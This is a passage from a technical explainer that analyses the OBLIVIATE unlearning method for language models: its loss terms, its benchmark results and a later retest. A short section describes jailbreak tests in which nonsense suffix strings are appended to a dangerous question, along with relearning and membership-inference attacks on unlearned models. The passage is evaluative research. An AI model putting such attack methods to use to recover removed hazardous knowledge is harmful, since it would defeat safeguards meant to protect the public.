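Here $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and the developer chooses a small rank $r$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in a model like Llama 2 7B, has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Xu and colleagues do not state their rank. They attach adapters to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and to the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. They describe the perceptrons as crucial for storing the model's knowledge.

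In the standard recipe, $B$ starts at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of the original model. Switching the adapters off restores the original at any point in training, which saves memory when the loss needs it as a teacher. But anyone who gets the adapters as a separate file can also switch them off and recover everything the model was supposed to forget, so a developer has to merge $BA$ into $W$ before publishing an unlearned model. LoRA is common in this field. Li and colleagues used it for SIU, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also trains only adapters on a frozen model.

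Xu and colleagues use the same optimiser settings for every dataset. The learning rate rises during warm-up to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then decays to a tenth of that. They clip gradients at 1.0, scaling down any gradient whose overall length exceeds that value, which limits how far a single extreme batch can move the weights.

The adapters train on the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{distillation}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{world-fact}}$$

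| Term | Text given to the student | What the student's output should match |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Forget document | A prediction on the same document with the target tokens removed |
| Distillation | Forget document | Two teachers' logits on paired documents of other kinds |
| World-fact | WikiText | The original model's prediction on the same text |

Xu and colleagues state each term in one line, without worked examples or gradient analysis. The toy numbers and derivations below are based on their formulas but are not in their paper.

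### Removing a token from a prediction

The masked loss compares two distributions over the vocabulary, one of which excludes the target tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The best friend of Harry Potter is", the vocabulary has four tokens, and "Ron" is the only target.

| | Ron | Tom | Boy | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.757 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.038 |
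| Probabilities with Ron's logit set to 0 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| Probabilities with Ron's logit set to −∞ | 0 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |

Xu and colleagues describe this step in two ways that do not agree. They describe the pre-processing as setting the logits of target tokens to zero before the softmax, but they describe the loss as setting the probabilities of those tokens to zero. A logit of 0 still gives a probability of 0.134 here, which is $e^0 = 1$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Only a logit of minus infinity gives a probability of exactly 0.

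Setting the logit to 0 can even make the target more likely. Only the differences between logits matter, so −1, −3, −3 and −4 give the same prediction as 3, 1, 1 and 0. If the logit for "Ron" moves from −1 to 0, its probability rises from 0.757 to 0.895. Negative logits are common, and Xu and colleagues' overview diagram includes some. Since Xu and colleagues say they want a zero probability of generating the target content, the sensible reading is that the mask sets target logits to minus infinity or a very large negative number, and the rest of this section assumes that. Using a literal zero will give a much weaker and less predictable loss.

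### The masked loss as −ln(1 − q)

Written out over positions $t$ and vocabulary entries $j$, the masked loss is

$$L_{\text{masked}} = \sum_{d\in D_f}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\tilde{p}_{t,j}\,\log\frac{\tilde{p}_{t,j}}{q_{t,j}}$$

where $q$ is the student's distribution and $\tilde{p}$ is the masked one. The sum runs over every position in the forget documents, whether or not the next word there is a name.

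Assume first that the mask acts on the student's own current prediction. Let $T$ be the set of target tokens and $q=\sum_{j\in T}q_j$ their total probability at one position. Masking sets the targets to zero, and the softmax scales everything else up to fill the gap:

$$\tilde{p}_j=\begin{cases}0 & j\in T\\[2pt] \dfrac{q_j}{1-q} & j\notin T\end{cases}$$

For every token that remains, the ratio $\tilde{p}_j/q_j$ is the same number, $1/(1-q)$. It comes out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1:

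$$\text{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,q)=\sum_{j\notin T}\tilde{p}_j\,\log\frac{1}{1-q}=-\ln(1-q)$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.757, so the loss is −ln 0.243 = 1.416. The loss does not depend on how the other 0.243 is divided among "Tom", "Boy" and "the". It is 0.01 at a position where names have a total probability of 0.01, and 4.6 where their total probability is 0.99.

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability, to stop language models from repeating themselves. With one target token, this penalty is identical to the masked loss. With several, it adds up separate logarithms, whereas the masked loss sums the probabilities first and takes one logarithm. If two names have a probability of 0.45 each, the unlikelihood penalty is 1.20 and the masked loss is 2.30. The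 paper also combines the penalty with the ordinary training loss on the word that should come next, so the model learns what to write instead, which the masked loss does not teach.

The derivatives with respect to the logits show where the probability goes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}=q_j\ \ (j\in T),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}=-\,q_j\,\frac{q}{1-q}\ \ (j\notin T)$$

A descent step lowers the logit of "Ron" with a strength of 0.757 and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, 0.320 each for "Tom" and "Boy" and 0.118 for "the". The tokens that were already most probable therefore rise the most. If GPT-4o had left "Ronald" off the target list and "Ronald" stood in the place of "Tom", its probability would rise towards 0.422. Zhai and colleagues object that gradient ascent may move probability from one token to a synonym, and that objection applies here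 too.

Xu and colleagues compare the masked loss to gradient ascent because both use "negative" updates for aggressive forgetting. But gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is already near zero, whereas the masked loss pushes with strength $q_j$, which shrinks along with the probability. When the name's probability has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent pushes with strength 0.99 and the masked loss with 0.01. The masked loss also cannot fall below zero. Like NPO, it reaches its minimum only when the probability is exactly zero, so the logit keeps drifting down ever more slowly. The masked loss is still aggressive in that it penalizes any remaining probability, even what a model retrained without the novels would assign, since "Ron" and "Harry" are ordinary names that such a model would sometimes predict.

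### Frozen or current model

The derivation assumed that the masked distribution comes from the current student, but it could instead come from the frozen original model. Xu and colleagues do not make clear which they use. Their formula has the same symbol, $\theta$, for the masked and unmasked distributions, which suggests one model. But they call the unmasked distribution "original", and their overview diagram labels the logits that enter the mask as those of the original model. Li and colleagues, by contrast, use different symbols in SIU for the frozen model and the one in training.

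The two versions agree at the first step, when the student is still a copy of the original. After that they diverge, and another short derivation shows by how much. Write $\tilde{p}$ for the original model's masked distribution and $\tilde{q}$ for the student's own prediction with the targets removed and the rest scaled up. Each remaining student probability is then $q_j=(1-q)\,\tilde{q}_j$, and

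$$\text{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,q)=-\ln(1-q)+\text{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,\tilde{q})$$

The frozen version is the current-model version plus a retention term, which keeps the student's predictions for all other words close to the original's. If a student assigns "Ron" a probability of 0, "the" 0.98, and "Tom" and "Boy" 0.01 each, it has the best possible loss of 0 under the current-model version but a loss of 2.88 under the frozen version.

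Most words in a novel are not names. Where the original model can recite the next ordinary word of a memorised passage, the frozen version trains the student to keep reciting it, while the current-model version barely pushes that word's probability up or down. So neither version directly lowers the probability of memorised prose that contains no listed token, and the prose is most of what matters to a copyright owner.

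One result in the paper suggests that OBLIVIATE uses the current-model version. When Xu and colleagues trained on the masked loss alone, the model stopped writing fluent text. This collapse would be less likely under the frozen version, which contains its own retention term. The evidence is weak, because a high learning rate can wreck a model under either version. Anyone reproducing the method has to check the released code to see which version it uses.

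The frozen version also makes the comparison with SIU exact. SIU drops the target tokens from the KL sum but does not scale up the rest. If $p_T$ is the total probability that the original model gives to the targets, then at each position SIU's masked sum equals

$$\sum_{j\notin T}p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}=(1-p_T)\Big[\text{KL}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,q)+\ln(1-p_T)\Big]$$

The second logarithm is a constant, so SIU's gradient is OBLIVIATE's gradient multiplied by $1-p_T$. Where the original model assigns a name 99 per cent probability, the gradient from SIU's vocabulary mask is a hundredth the size of OBLIVIATE's. SIU's token mask can also skip such positions, whereas OBLIVIATE trains on all of them. Xu and colleagues describe their loss as more focused and more aggressive than SIU's, and in the frozen reading the difference is the factor $1-p_T$.

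### The distillation loss

To keep the student fluent, Xu and colleagues train two teachers, one on the generic documents and one on the other-style documents. The loss is the mean squared error between logits:

$$L_{\text{distillation}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\,\text{MSE}\big(P(\theta_{x_1}),\,P'(\theta_{x_2})\big)$$

Ordinary distillation gives the student and the teacher the same text, but this formula compares the student's logits on a forget-set document $x_1$ with a teacher's logits on its paired counterpart $x_2$. For example, the student's text so far might be "The best friend of Harry Potter is", while the paired text, a novel about a baker, begins "She took the bread out of the". The teacher's logit for "oven" will be high, so the loss trains the student to give "oven" a high logit as the next word in the Harry Potter sentence.

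The two texts are unrelated at that position. The pairing is probably not a slip in the notation, because the pipeline matches the texts' lengths, which a position-by-position comparison needs. Xu and colleagues may still have run both models on the same text in practice, which would make the term ordinary distillation. As they define it, the term penalises the student for predicting the forget text well, because a good prediction on $x_1$ will rarely resemble a good prediction on $x_2$.

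What would a student learn from such pairs? A mean squared error against a varying target is lowest at the target's average. Unless the student memorises which story goes with which chapter, its best response to a Harry Potter passage is therefore the average of the teachers' logits over many unrelated positions. Imagine just two such positions and three tokens:

| | Tom | ran | the |
|---|---|---|---|
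| Teacher's logits, position A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Teacher's logits, position B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The teacher ranks "the" second at both positions, with a probability of about 0.27. After averaging, "the" ranks first, with 0.58, because averaging favours words that are fairly likely at every position. Xu and colleagues claim that matching both teachers suppresses over-frequent tokens such as "a", but the formula as written would tend to boost them on the forget documents.

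The distillation loss is therefore at least partly a forgetting term. Unlike an ordinary retention term, it starts with a large gradient even if the teachers are identical to the original model, because the inputs differ. Its effect is closest to that of Yao and colleagues' random-answer term. It also covers what the masked loss misses, since it acts on every word of the memorised prose and not only on names.

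Xu and colleagues assign the distillation loss to the retain set, but in their formula only the teachers process the generic and other-style documents. The student processes forget documents and WikiText, so WikiText is the only material on which the loss trains the student to keep its old behaviour.

OBLIVIATE uses mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. The paper's reason is that cross-entropy gives too much weight to the most likely token, while squared error passes on the teacher's whole output. Squared error also did better in its experiments comparing the two. But squared error treats all entries equally, so a large error on one of them can barely change the loss. If, as is usual, the error is averaged over the vocabulary, a student logit that is off by 10 on one token out of 32,000 adds only 100 / 32,000, or about 0.003, to the loss.

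Xu and colleagues' formula contains one teacher distribution although there are two teachers, so it is unclear whether they add or average the two errors. They also do not specify whether the teachers start as copies of the original model. If so, both teachers have the Harry Potter novels in their weights, though they would rarely predict the characters' names in stories without those characters.

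### The world-fact loss

On WikiText, the student and the original model do receive the same passages:

$$L_{\text{world-fact}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{Wikipedia}}\,\text{CE}\big(P(\theta),\,P''(\theta)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the student's distribution and $P''$ the original model's. Xu and colleagues probably wrote the formula in the order used by the cross-entropy functions in common programming libraries, which take the student's output first and the target second. The loss is then $-\sum_j P''_j\log P_j$, which is lowest when the student matches the original model exactly. If the first argument instead supplied the weights, as in the definition of cross-entropy given earlier, the loss would be $-\sum_j P_j\log P''_j$, which would train the student to be overconfident. In the "Paris" example, a perfect copy of the original would score 0.832, and a student completely certain of "Paris" would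 score only 0.41.

Despite its name, the term does not check facts. Suppose the next word in a WikiText sentence is a year, and the original model gives one wrong year a probability of 0.7, the right year 0.2 and everything else 0.1. A student that copies these probabilities has a loss of 0.80. A student that gives the right year 0.7 and the wrong one 0.2 has a loss of 1.43, so training would push it back towards the original model's mistake.

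WikiText contains the right year as the next word, but the loss does not use that word at its own position, only as context for later predictions. The articles therefore serve as prompts for the original model's predictions about encyclopedic subjects, and almost any text on those subjects would serve the same purpose. Ordinary training on WikiText would reward the right year, and losses that check statements against an outside source form a separate group. Matching the original model is justified because the developer asked only for the removal of one body of material. It preserves the model's errors as well as its knowledge.

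Unlike SIU's KL term, the world-fact loss has no mask, so it will train the student to predict a target token again wherever a WikiText passage makes that token likely, for instance in an article about British cinema or children's fiction. Xu and colleagues mention no filter for such passages. The problem hardly arises for TOFU, because the authors in TOFU are fictional. It could be serious for WMDP, because encyclopedia articles on viruses and network security share much of their vocabulary with the forget set.

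Xu and colleagues argue that the distillation and world-fact losses together make forgetting depend on context, so that the model withholds information in harmful contexts and keeps it in harmless ones. The loss distinguishes only two contexts, forget documents and Wikipedia articles. A model can lower the total loss by telling them apart, and its behaviour on other text, such as a news story or a casual question, then depends on how the adapters generalise. Yao and colleagues met a version of this problem when their forget and retain texts had different formats.

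### The weights

Xu and colleagues chose weights of 0.2 for distillation and 0.7 for world facts by grid search, training with several combinations and keeping the best. For Harry Potter they report five combinations, with each weight ranging from 0.1 to 2. They kept the same pair for every dataset and model, whereas Yao and colleagues had to vary their ascent weight forty-fold.

The weights of 0.2 on distillation and 0.7 on world facts are not directly comparable, because the terms have different units. The masked and world-fact losses are logarithms of probabilities, while the distillation loss is a squared difference between raw scores (logits). The size of this difference varies between models. If one model's logits, and its teachers', are typically twice as large as another's, its distillation loss will be about four times as large, so a weight of 0.2 will make the term count for far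 more relative to the other two.

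## OBLIVIATE: what the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested OBLIVIATE on Harry Potter, WMDP and TOFU. For Harry Potter they used the chat version of Llama 2 7B. For WMDP they used Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. For TOFU they used Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the benchmark's fictional authors. They list the models' small size and the lack of tests on news articles as limitations.

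### Baselines and measures

| Baseline | What it does |
|---|---|
| GA | Gradient ascent on the forget set |
| Grad. Diff | Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set |
| KL Min | Gradient ascent plus a KL retention term |
| NPO, NPO_GD, NPO_KL | NPO alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL term |
| Adv_GA, Adv_NPO | GA and NPO with simulated attacks during training |
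| RL | Trains the model to predict random tokens on the forget set |
| Pref. Opt | Trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer |
| WHP | Trains the model on generic substitutes for the novels' distinctive terms |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal activations on forget-set text |
| ELM | Trains adapters with separate losses for erasing, retention and coherent text |

Besides question accuracy, MMLU and GPT-4o's fluency ratings, Xu and colleagues report four membership inference scores and a memorization score of their own. The simplest membership score is perplexity, the exponential of the average training loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. Spreading probability evenly over Llama 2's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. The usual membership test treats low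 perplexity as a sign that a text was in the training data, so Xu and colleagues count higher perplexity on the forget set as better. Of the other three scores, one compares perplexity with that of a reference model, one compares it with how far the text compresses, and one uses only the 20 per cent of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

Their own score is document-level remnant memorization accuracy, or DRMA. It adds up, over each document, the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, then averages the totals over the $M$ documents:

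$$\text{DRMA}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{d}\sum_{t}a_{d,t}$$

Here $a_{d,t}$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$ of document $d$, given the true text before it. If the model gives the correct tokens of a short document probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, its DRMA is 2.0. That is the number of tokens it would get right on average if it guessed one at each position. The motive is delayed leakage. After a prompt about a boy's magical heritage, the model may give "Hogwarts" a very low probability, and a check of the next token will find nothing. Several sentences later the context has built up and the word comes out. DRMA adds up the whole document, so it catches this.

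The DRMA formula does not divide by document length, so scores on different datasets are not comparable. It also counts every word, including "the" and "said", which a model that had never seen the novels would often guess correctly. Zero is therefore the wrong target, although Xu and colleagues treat lower as better throughout. On TOFU, the retrained reference scores 31.26.

### Scores on the three test beds

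For Harry Potter, the "Forgetting" column below gives accuracy on four-option and two-option questions about the novels, and for WMDP it gives accuracy on biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. These accuracies should fall to chance. For TOFU, where the model must forget 10 per cent of the authors, the column gives the forget-quality p-value, which should be high. Utility is MMLU accuracy for Harry Potter and WMDP, and the benchmark's composite score for TOFU.

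| Test and model | Method | Forgetting | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Llama 2 7B chat | Original | 37.6 / 62.1 | 46.4 | 4.02 |
| | OBLIVIATE | 25.8 / 49.6 | 45.6 | 4.11 |
| | ELM | 33.9 / 62.2 | 45.8 | 3.92 |
| | NPO | 30.7 / 60.2 | 44.9 | 2.97 |
| | GA | 26.4 / 49.9 | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| WMDP, Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 / 44.3 | 58.5 | 2.97 |
| | OBLIVIATE | 26.9 / 24.3 | 56.1 | 3.00 |
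| | RMU | 30.5 / 27.3 | 57.5 | 2.92 |
| | ELM | 29.7 / 27.2 | 56.6 | 2.99 |
| | GA | 24.7 / 26.9 | 23.0 | 1.00 |
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | Retrained reference | 1.00 | 62.4 | 3.63 |
| | OBLIVIATE | 0.941 | 62.4 | 3.08 |
| | NPO | 0.848 | 1.2 | 3.02 |
| | NPO_GD | 0.210 | 63.3 | 2.94 |

On the Harry Potter test, only OBLIVIATE brought accuracy down to chance without severely damaging the model. The test is not very sensitive, since the original Llama 2 answered only 37.6 per cent of the four-option questions correctly. Xu and colleagues list RMU among the baselines for this test but give no score for it.

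WMDP leaves more room to measure a drop in accuracy. Across the four models, OBLIVIATE cut biosecurity accuracy from 64–71 per cent to 27–32 per cent and lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 4 points. ELM came close, with biosecurity accuracy 0.3 to 5.7 points higher than OBLIVIATE's on every model and MMLU scores within about a point. The methods differed more in computing time on Zephyr, where ELM took almost 23 hours, OBLIVIATE 17 minutes and RMU 2 minutes. Xu and colleagues still list the computation required as a limitation, along with the reliance on a commercial model to prepare the data.

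Some of the other comparisons look too easy. NPO left Zephyr's biosecurity accuracy at 63.5 per cent, barely below the original 64.4, which suggests that its settings were too weak to change the model much. The fluency ratings on WMDP also separate the methods poorly, revealing only a total collapse. For almost every method, and for the original model, the mean is about 3 and the variance about 2, as they would be if GPT-4o gave each of its five ratings equally often.

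Xu and colleagues also plot forgetting on WMDP against the plain average of MMLU and fluency, and they place OBLIVIATE near the best available trade-offs. But MMLU runs from 0 to 100 and fluency from 1 to 5, so a fall from perfectly fluent text to gibberish lowers the average only as much as a four-point drop on MMLU.

### What each loss term contributed

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the Harry Potter task with one or both retention terms removed, to see what the terms do separately.

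| Loss | Four-option accuracy | Perplexity on the novels | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 37.58 | 42 | 46.38 | 4.02 |
| Masked loss only | 25.67 | 7.8 × 10¹² | 26.97 | 1.00 |
| Masked + world-fact | 24.70 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 40.41 | 4.09 |
| Masked + distillation | 25.02 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 44.24 | 3.37 |
| All three | 25.83 | 3.3 × 10⁴ | 45.64 | 4.11 |

The masked loss accounts for all the forgetting that the questions measure, but using it alone drops MMLU accuracy almost to chance, and GPT-4o gives every response the lowest rating. Adding either retention term reverses most of this damage.

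Distillation did more than the world-fact loss to preserve MMLU, and the world-fact loss did more to preserve fluency, although Xu and colleagues had assigned the two terms the opposite roles. Removing distillation lowered MMLU by 5.2 points and barely changed fluency (4.09 instead of 4.11), while removing the world-fact loss lowered MMLU by 1.4 points and fluency by 0.74. The fluency result makes some sense, since only the world-fact loss trains the student to predict ordinary prose as it did before. Why distillation does more for MMLU is less clear, and Xu and colleagues offer no explanation.

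Adding distillation to the masked loss raised perplexity on the Harry Potter novels by almost nine orders of magnitude. That fits the formula as Xu and colleagues wrote it, in which the distillation loss is partly a forgetting term. Strangely, the full loss contains the same term but gives a perplexity of only about 33,000. Even this best version of the model predicts the novels roughly as badly as uniform guessing over the vocabulary. A model that had never read them would do far better, because they are written in plain English.

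Xu and colleagues also tried cross-entropy instead of squared error in the distillation loss. MMLU changed little (44.90 against 45.64), but fluency dropped from 4.11 to 2.96. The two errors have different units, and they do not mention choosing a new weight for cross-entropy, so the test may have compared a tuned loss with an untuned one.

### The weight sweep and the missing repeats

The table below varies the world-fact weight, $\lambda_2$, whose final value is 0.7, and keeps the distillation weight, $\lambda_1$, at its final value of 0.2. The first row is the ablation without the world-fact loss, assuming it used the same $\lambda_1$.

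| $\lambda_2$ | Two-option accuracy | Perplexity on the novels | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 44.2 | 3.37 |
| 0.1 | 49.8 | 3.5 × 10⁴ | 45.3 | 2.98 |
| 0.7 | 49.6 | 3.3 × 10⁴ | 45.6 | 4.11 |
| 2.0 | 52.2 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 45.6 | 3.53 |

MMLU rises smoothly and levels off, as one would expect from a retention term. The other metrics do not seem to respond steadily to the weight. Fluency falls, rises and falls again. Perplexity drops by 17 orders of magnitude when $\lambda_2$ goes from 0 to 0.1, then rises by six orders of magnitude when it goes from 0.7 to 2.0. Xu and colleagues say that larger weights strengthen regularization, which improves resistance to membership inference at some cost in forget quality. That might explain the last row, but not the first.

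The experiments also included two settings with $\lambda_2$ at 0.2. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.1, MMLU was 43.6 and fluency 2.89. With $\lambda_1$ at 2.0, both were nearly back to normal (45.5 and 3.97), but accuracy on the two-option questions was 57.8 per cent, more than halfway back from chance to the original 62.1. Too much distillation evidently undoes forgetting.

Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining differences is noise. They average five GPT-4o ratings of the same responses from the same trained model, so variation among the ratings reflects the judge, not the training. A difference of 0.02 in fluency between two versions of the loss could easily be chance, and perhaps one of 0.5 could be too. They also seem to have chosen the loss weights using the same scores they report, which will make the chosen setting look somewhat better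 than it is.

### A good p-value and an extreme perplexity

OBLIVIATE's best-looking result is on TOFU when the model must forget 10 per cent of the authors. Its utility equals that of the retrained reference, and a test found no significant difference between their truth ratios (p = 0.941). However, its perplexity on the forget set is 1.66 × 10¹⁶, compared with 38.7 for the reference.

Taking the logarithm gives an average loss per token of about 37, so the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of around 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Uniform guessing would give it 3 × 10⁻⁵. A model with no information about an author would spread probability across many possible tokens rather than almost entirely ruling out the correct one.

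The same model can pass the test because the truth ratio divides one probability by another, so any factor common to both cancels. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.016 and the correct one 0.020, after adjusting for length. If an unlearned model gives them 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷, both models have a truth ratio of 0.8. The test checks whether the correct answer is still more probable than the wrong ones, so it cannot detect that the unlearned model no longer gives either a reasonable probability.

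This is over-forgetting, and it can expose what the developer removed. OBLIVIATE beats the standard membership test, which looks for texts that the model predicts too well, but an attacker could instead look for texts that it predicts extremely badly. OBLIVIATE's utility score suggests that the model still treats the remaining invented authors normally, so someone with access to token probabilities could run through a list of names and flag those whose biographies have a perplexity in the quadrillions. That would harm anyone who had asked for deletion. The attacker would learn much less if the suppression also covers authors who were never in the training data, but Xu and colleagues do not report perplexity for such authors.

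In its ablation, OBLIVIATE treats the inflated membership scores of the masked loss alone as a sign of over-forgetting, including a score of 26.24 on the comparison with a reference model. On TOFU, the full loss scores 25.40 on the same measure, compared with −0.48 for the retrained reference, but the paper presents this as a strong forgetting result.

### Small forget sets and blank answers

With less to forget, OBLIVIATE has the opposite problem.

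| Authors to forget | p-value | DRMA, OBLIVIATE / reference | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 42.57 / 32.37 | 64.1 | 3.72 |
| 5 per cent | 3.93 × 10⁻³ | 25.81 / 31.77 | 62.8 | 3.61 |
| 10 per cent | 0.941 | 0.09 / 31.26 | 62.4 | 3.08 |

With only 40 questions in the smallest set, a p-value of 2.66 × 10⁻⁷ requires a gap of roughly 60 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. The four baselines that Xu and colleagues ran on this set also failed, but by less, with p-values between 0.003 and 0.014. The DRMA column shows that OBLIVIATE still predicts the forget set better than the reference does at 1 per cent, and far worse at 10 per cent. The same loss with the same weights therefore leads to too little forgetting on the small forget set and too much on the large one.

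Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a large forget set, which they list as a limitation, but they do not test why. One possible reason is the number of updates, since a pass over 40 documents gives the adapters a tenth of the training that a pass over 400 does. If so, more passes might help, though it would be hard to know when to stop. This limitation is a problem for privacy because a deletion request from one person will usually concern only a handful of documents.

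OBLIVIATE's example outputs show the other failure. The model returns a blank when asked about a book by one of the removed authors, but answers sensibly when the same question omits the author's name. It also returns a blank when asked how to make a computer virus, but responds when asked how to build a computer. Xu and colleagues regard such pairs as evidence of context-aware forgetting, in which particular combinations of words trigger the suppression. The pairs do show that forgetting is selective, at least for the few prompts in the paper. But when a blank appears only with certain names, any user can learn which names are on the removal list without access to probabilities.

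Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes produces gibberish or nothing at all on sensitive prompts, which they describe as a shortfall in fluency that still indicates effective unlearning. On TOFU, they also argue that the retrained reference model is not a strict gold standard, because it too produces related answers. When asked about a book on engineering leadership, the reference model answers that the author gives practical guidance to aspiring engineering leaders. But anyone could guess this from the book's title, which is in the prompt. The reference model has no knowledge to suppress here, and a model that matched it would make the same guess. An empty answer may be fine for a developer who wants to remove a capability, but it is an error if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data.

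### Relearning, quantization and jailbreaks

In the first version of the OBLIVIATE paper, Xu and colleagues tested only membership inference attacks. For the conference version, they added three others, all on WMDP.

The relearning test trained the unlearned Zephyr on 10 per cent of the forget set. Biosecurity accuracy, which unlearning had cut from 64.4 to 26.9 per cent, rose to 49.2, recovering about 60 per cent of the loss. The other methods recovered more, with RMU returning to 57.2 per cent, plain gradient ascent to 56.3 and ELM to 52.7. On cybersecurity, OBLIVIATE rose from 24.3 to 31.2 per cent, slightly above Adv_GA's 30.7. The claim that OBLIVIATE best suppresses recovery therefore holds for biosecurity but narrowly fails for cybersecurity. The memorization score, DRMA, is less encouraging, since it rose from 128 to 947, against 1,015 before unlearning. Some of the rise must be new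 learning, because the attacker's texts are on the tested subjects, but we can't tell how much without a control model that never had the knowledge.

Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels to save memory. It can reverse unlearning when the method has changed the weights so little that the old and new values round to the same level. After quantization, OBLIVIATE's biosecurity accuracy rose only from 26.9 to 29.5 per cent. This does little to distinguish it from the five rivals in the same test, which ended between 28.3 and 31.3 per cent. OBLIVIATE's high learning rate probably changes the weights enough for the unlearning to survive the rounding.

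The evidence on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, consists of five examples. Four of them append different strings of nonsense to the same dangerous question. The model replies with harmless, unrelated text, such as a student's personal statement or a programming exercise. But five examples are too few to establish a success rate, and Xu and colleagues do not show the original model's replies to the same prompts or say which model they optimised the strings against.

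### The 2026 retest

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) retests OBLIVIATE on all three test beds. It is not an independent replication, because all four OBLIVIATE authors are among its nine authors. However, it averages results over five random seeds, uses partly different models, and focuses mainly on the data rather than on OBLIVIATE.

BiForget, the paper's subject, generates the forget set using the model that is to be unlearned. For a broad subject such as Harry Potter, it prompts the model to list characters and concepts, then to write text about each. It stops when more text no longer adds much variety, as measured by the distances between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It then adds text obtained with jailbreak prompts, along with question-answer pairs to which the model gives suspiciously high probability. For single facts, as in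 TOFU, it has the model rephrase each statement. The idea is that the model's own output should match what the model has learned more closely than text from a stronger outside model. The Harry Potter forget set has 4,122 chunks of 128 tokens each, compared with 8,401 in the novels, and took about five hours to generate on one GPU.

For Harry Potter, OBLIVIATE used a benchmark that has a fan wiki as its retain set and includes a retrained reference model, which the 2025 test lacked. The verbatim score measures how well the model reproduces the novels, and the knowledge score measures how well it answers questions about them. The leak score compares a membership test on the unlearned model with the same test on the reference model, and it should lie between −5 and 5. Utility is performance on the retain set.

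| Method and forget data | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| OBLIVIATE, novels | 0 | 0 | −5.8 | 9.1 |
| OBLIVIATE, BiForget | 0 | 0 | −7.6 | 15.6 |
| GA + KL, BiForget | 11.1 | 14.8 | −39.2 | 20.7 |
| NPO + KL, BiForget | 11.4 | 12.8 | −39.5 | 20.8 |

OBLIVIATE lost 88 per cent of the reference's utility with the novels as forget set, and 79 per cent with BiForget's text. In 2025, its MMLU score had dropped by only 0.7 points. The loss is probably larger here because the retain questions concern the same fictional world as the forget set. A loss function that suppresses "Hogwarts" everywhere in the vocabulary will ruin answers about a fan wiki, but MMLU has no questions about Hogwarts. The other losses also kept little utility, so the benchmark is hard for all of them. OBLIVIATE's leak score is by far the closest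 to zero, but that may partly be a by-product of the damage, because membership tests work poorly on a model that assigns equally low probability to every Harry Potter text.

Xu and colleagues mark scores of zero for verbatim and knowledge memorization as the best results. Zero is too low by the standard of the reference model, which still answers 28.9 per cent of the questions despite never having trained on the novels.

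The WMDP retest used the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, which the 2025 paper also used. OBLIVIATE with the official forget set left biosecurity accuracy at 32.1 per cent and MMLU at 61.7, almost exactly the earlier figures of 31.9 and 61.7. But Xu and colleagues also tested GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and accuracy there fell from 73.1 to 64.9 per cent, a drop not reflected in the MMLU scores. RMU lowered GSM8K accuracy by only half a point.

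In 2025, RMU had left this model's biosecurity accuracy at 66.8 per cent. In the retest, after a search over its settings, RMU lowered that accuracy to 28.4 per cent, below OBLIVIATE's result on the same data, though its MMLU score was also lower (59.1). The first comparison had evidently run RMU with poor settings, which explained most of OBLIVIATE's lead on that model.

The choice of forget texts mattered even more than the choice of loss. OBLIVIATE's accuracy on biosecurity fell to 24.4 per cent with BiForget's text but stayed between 59 and 63 per cent with three alternative synthetic or filtered sets. BiForget did less well on cybersecurity, where the official texts gave lower accuracy for all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which limits the quality of the texts it can write.

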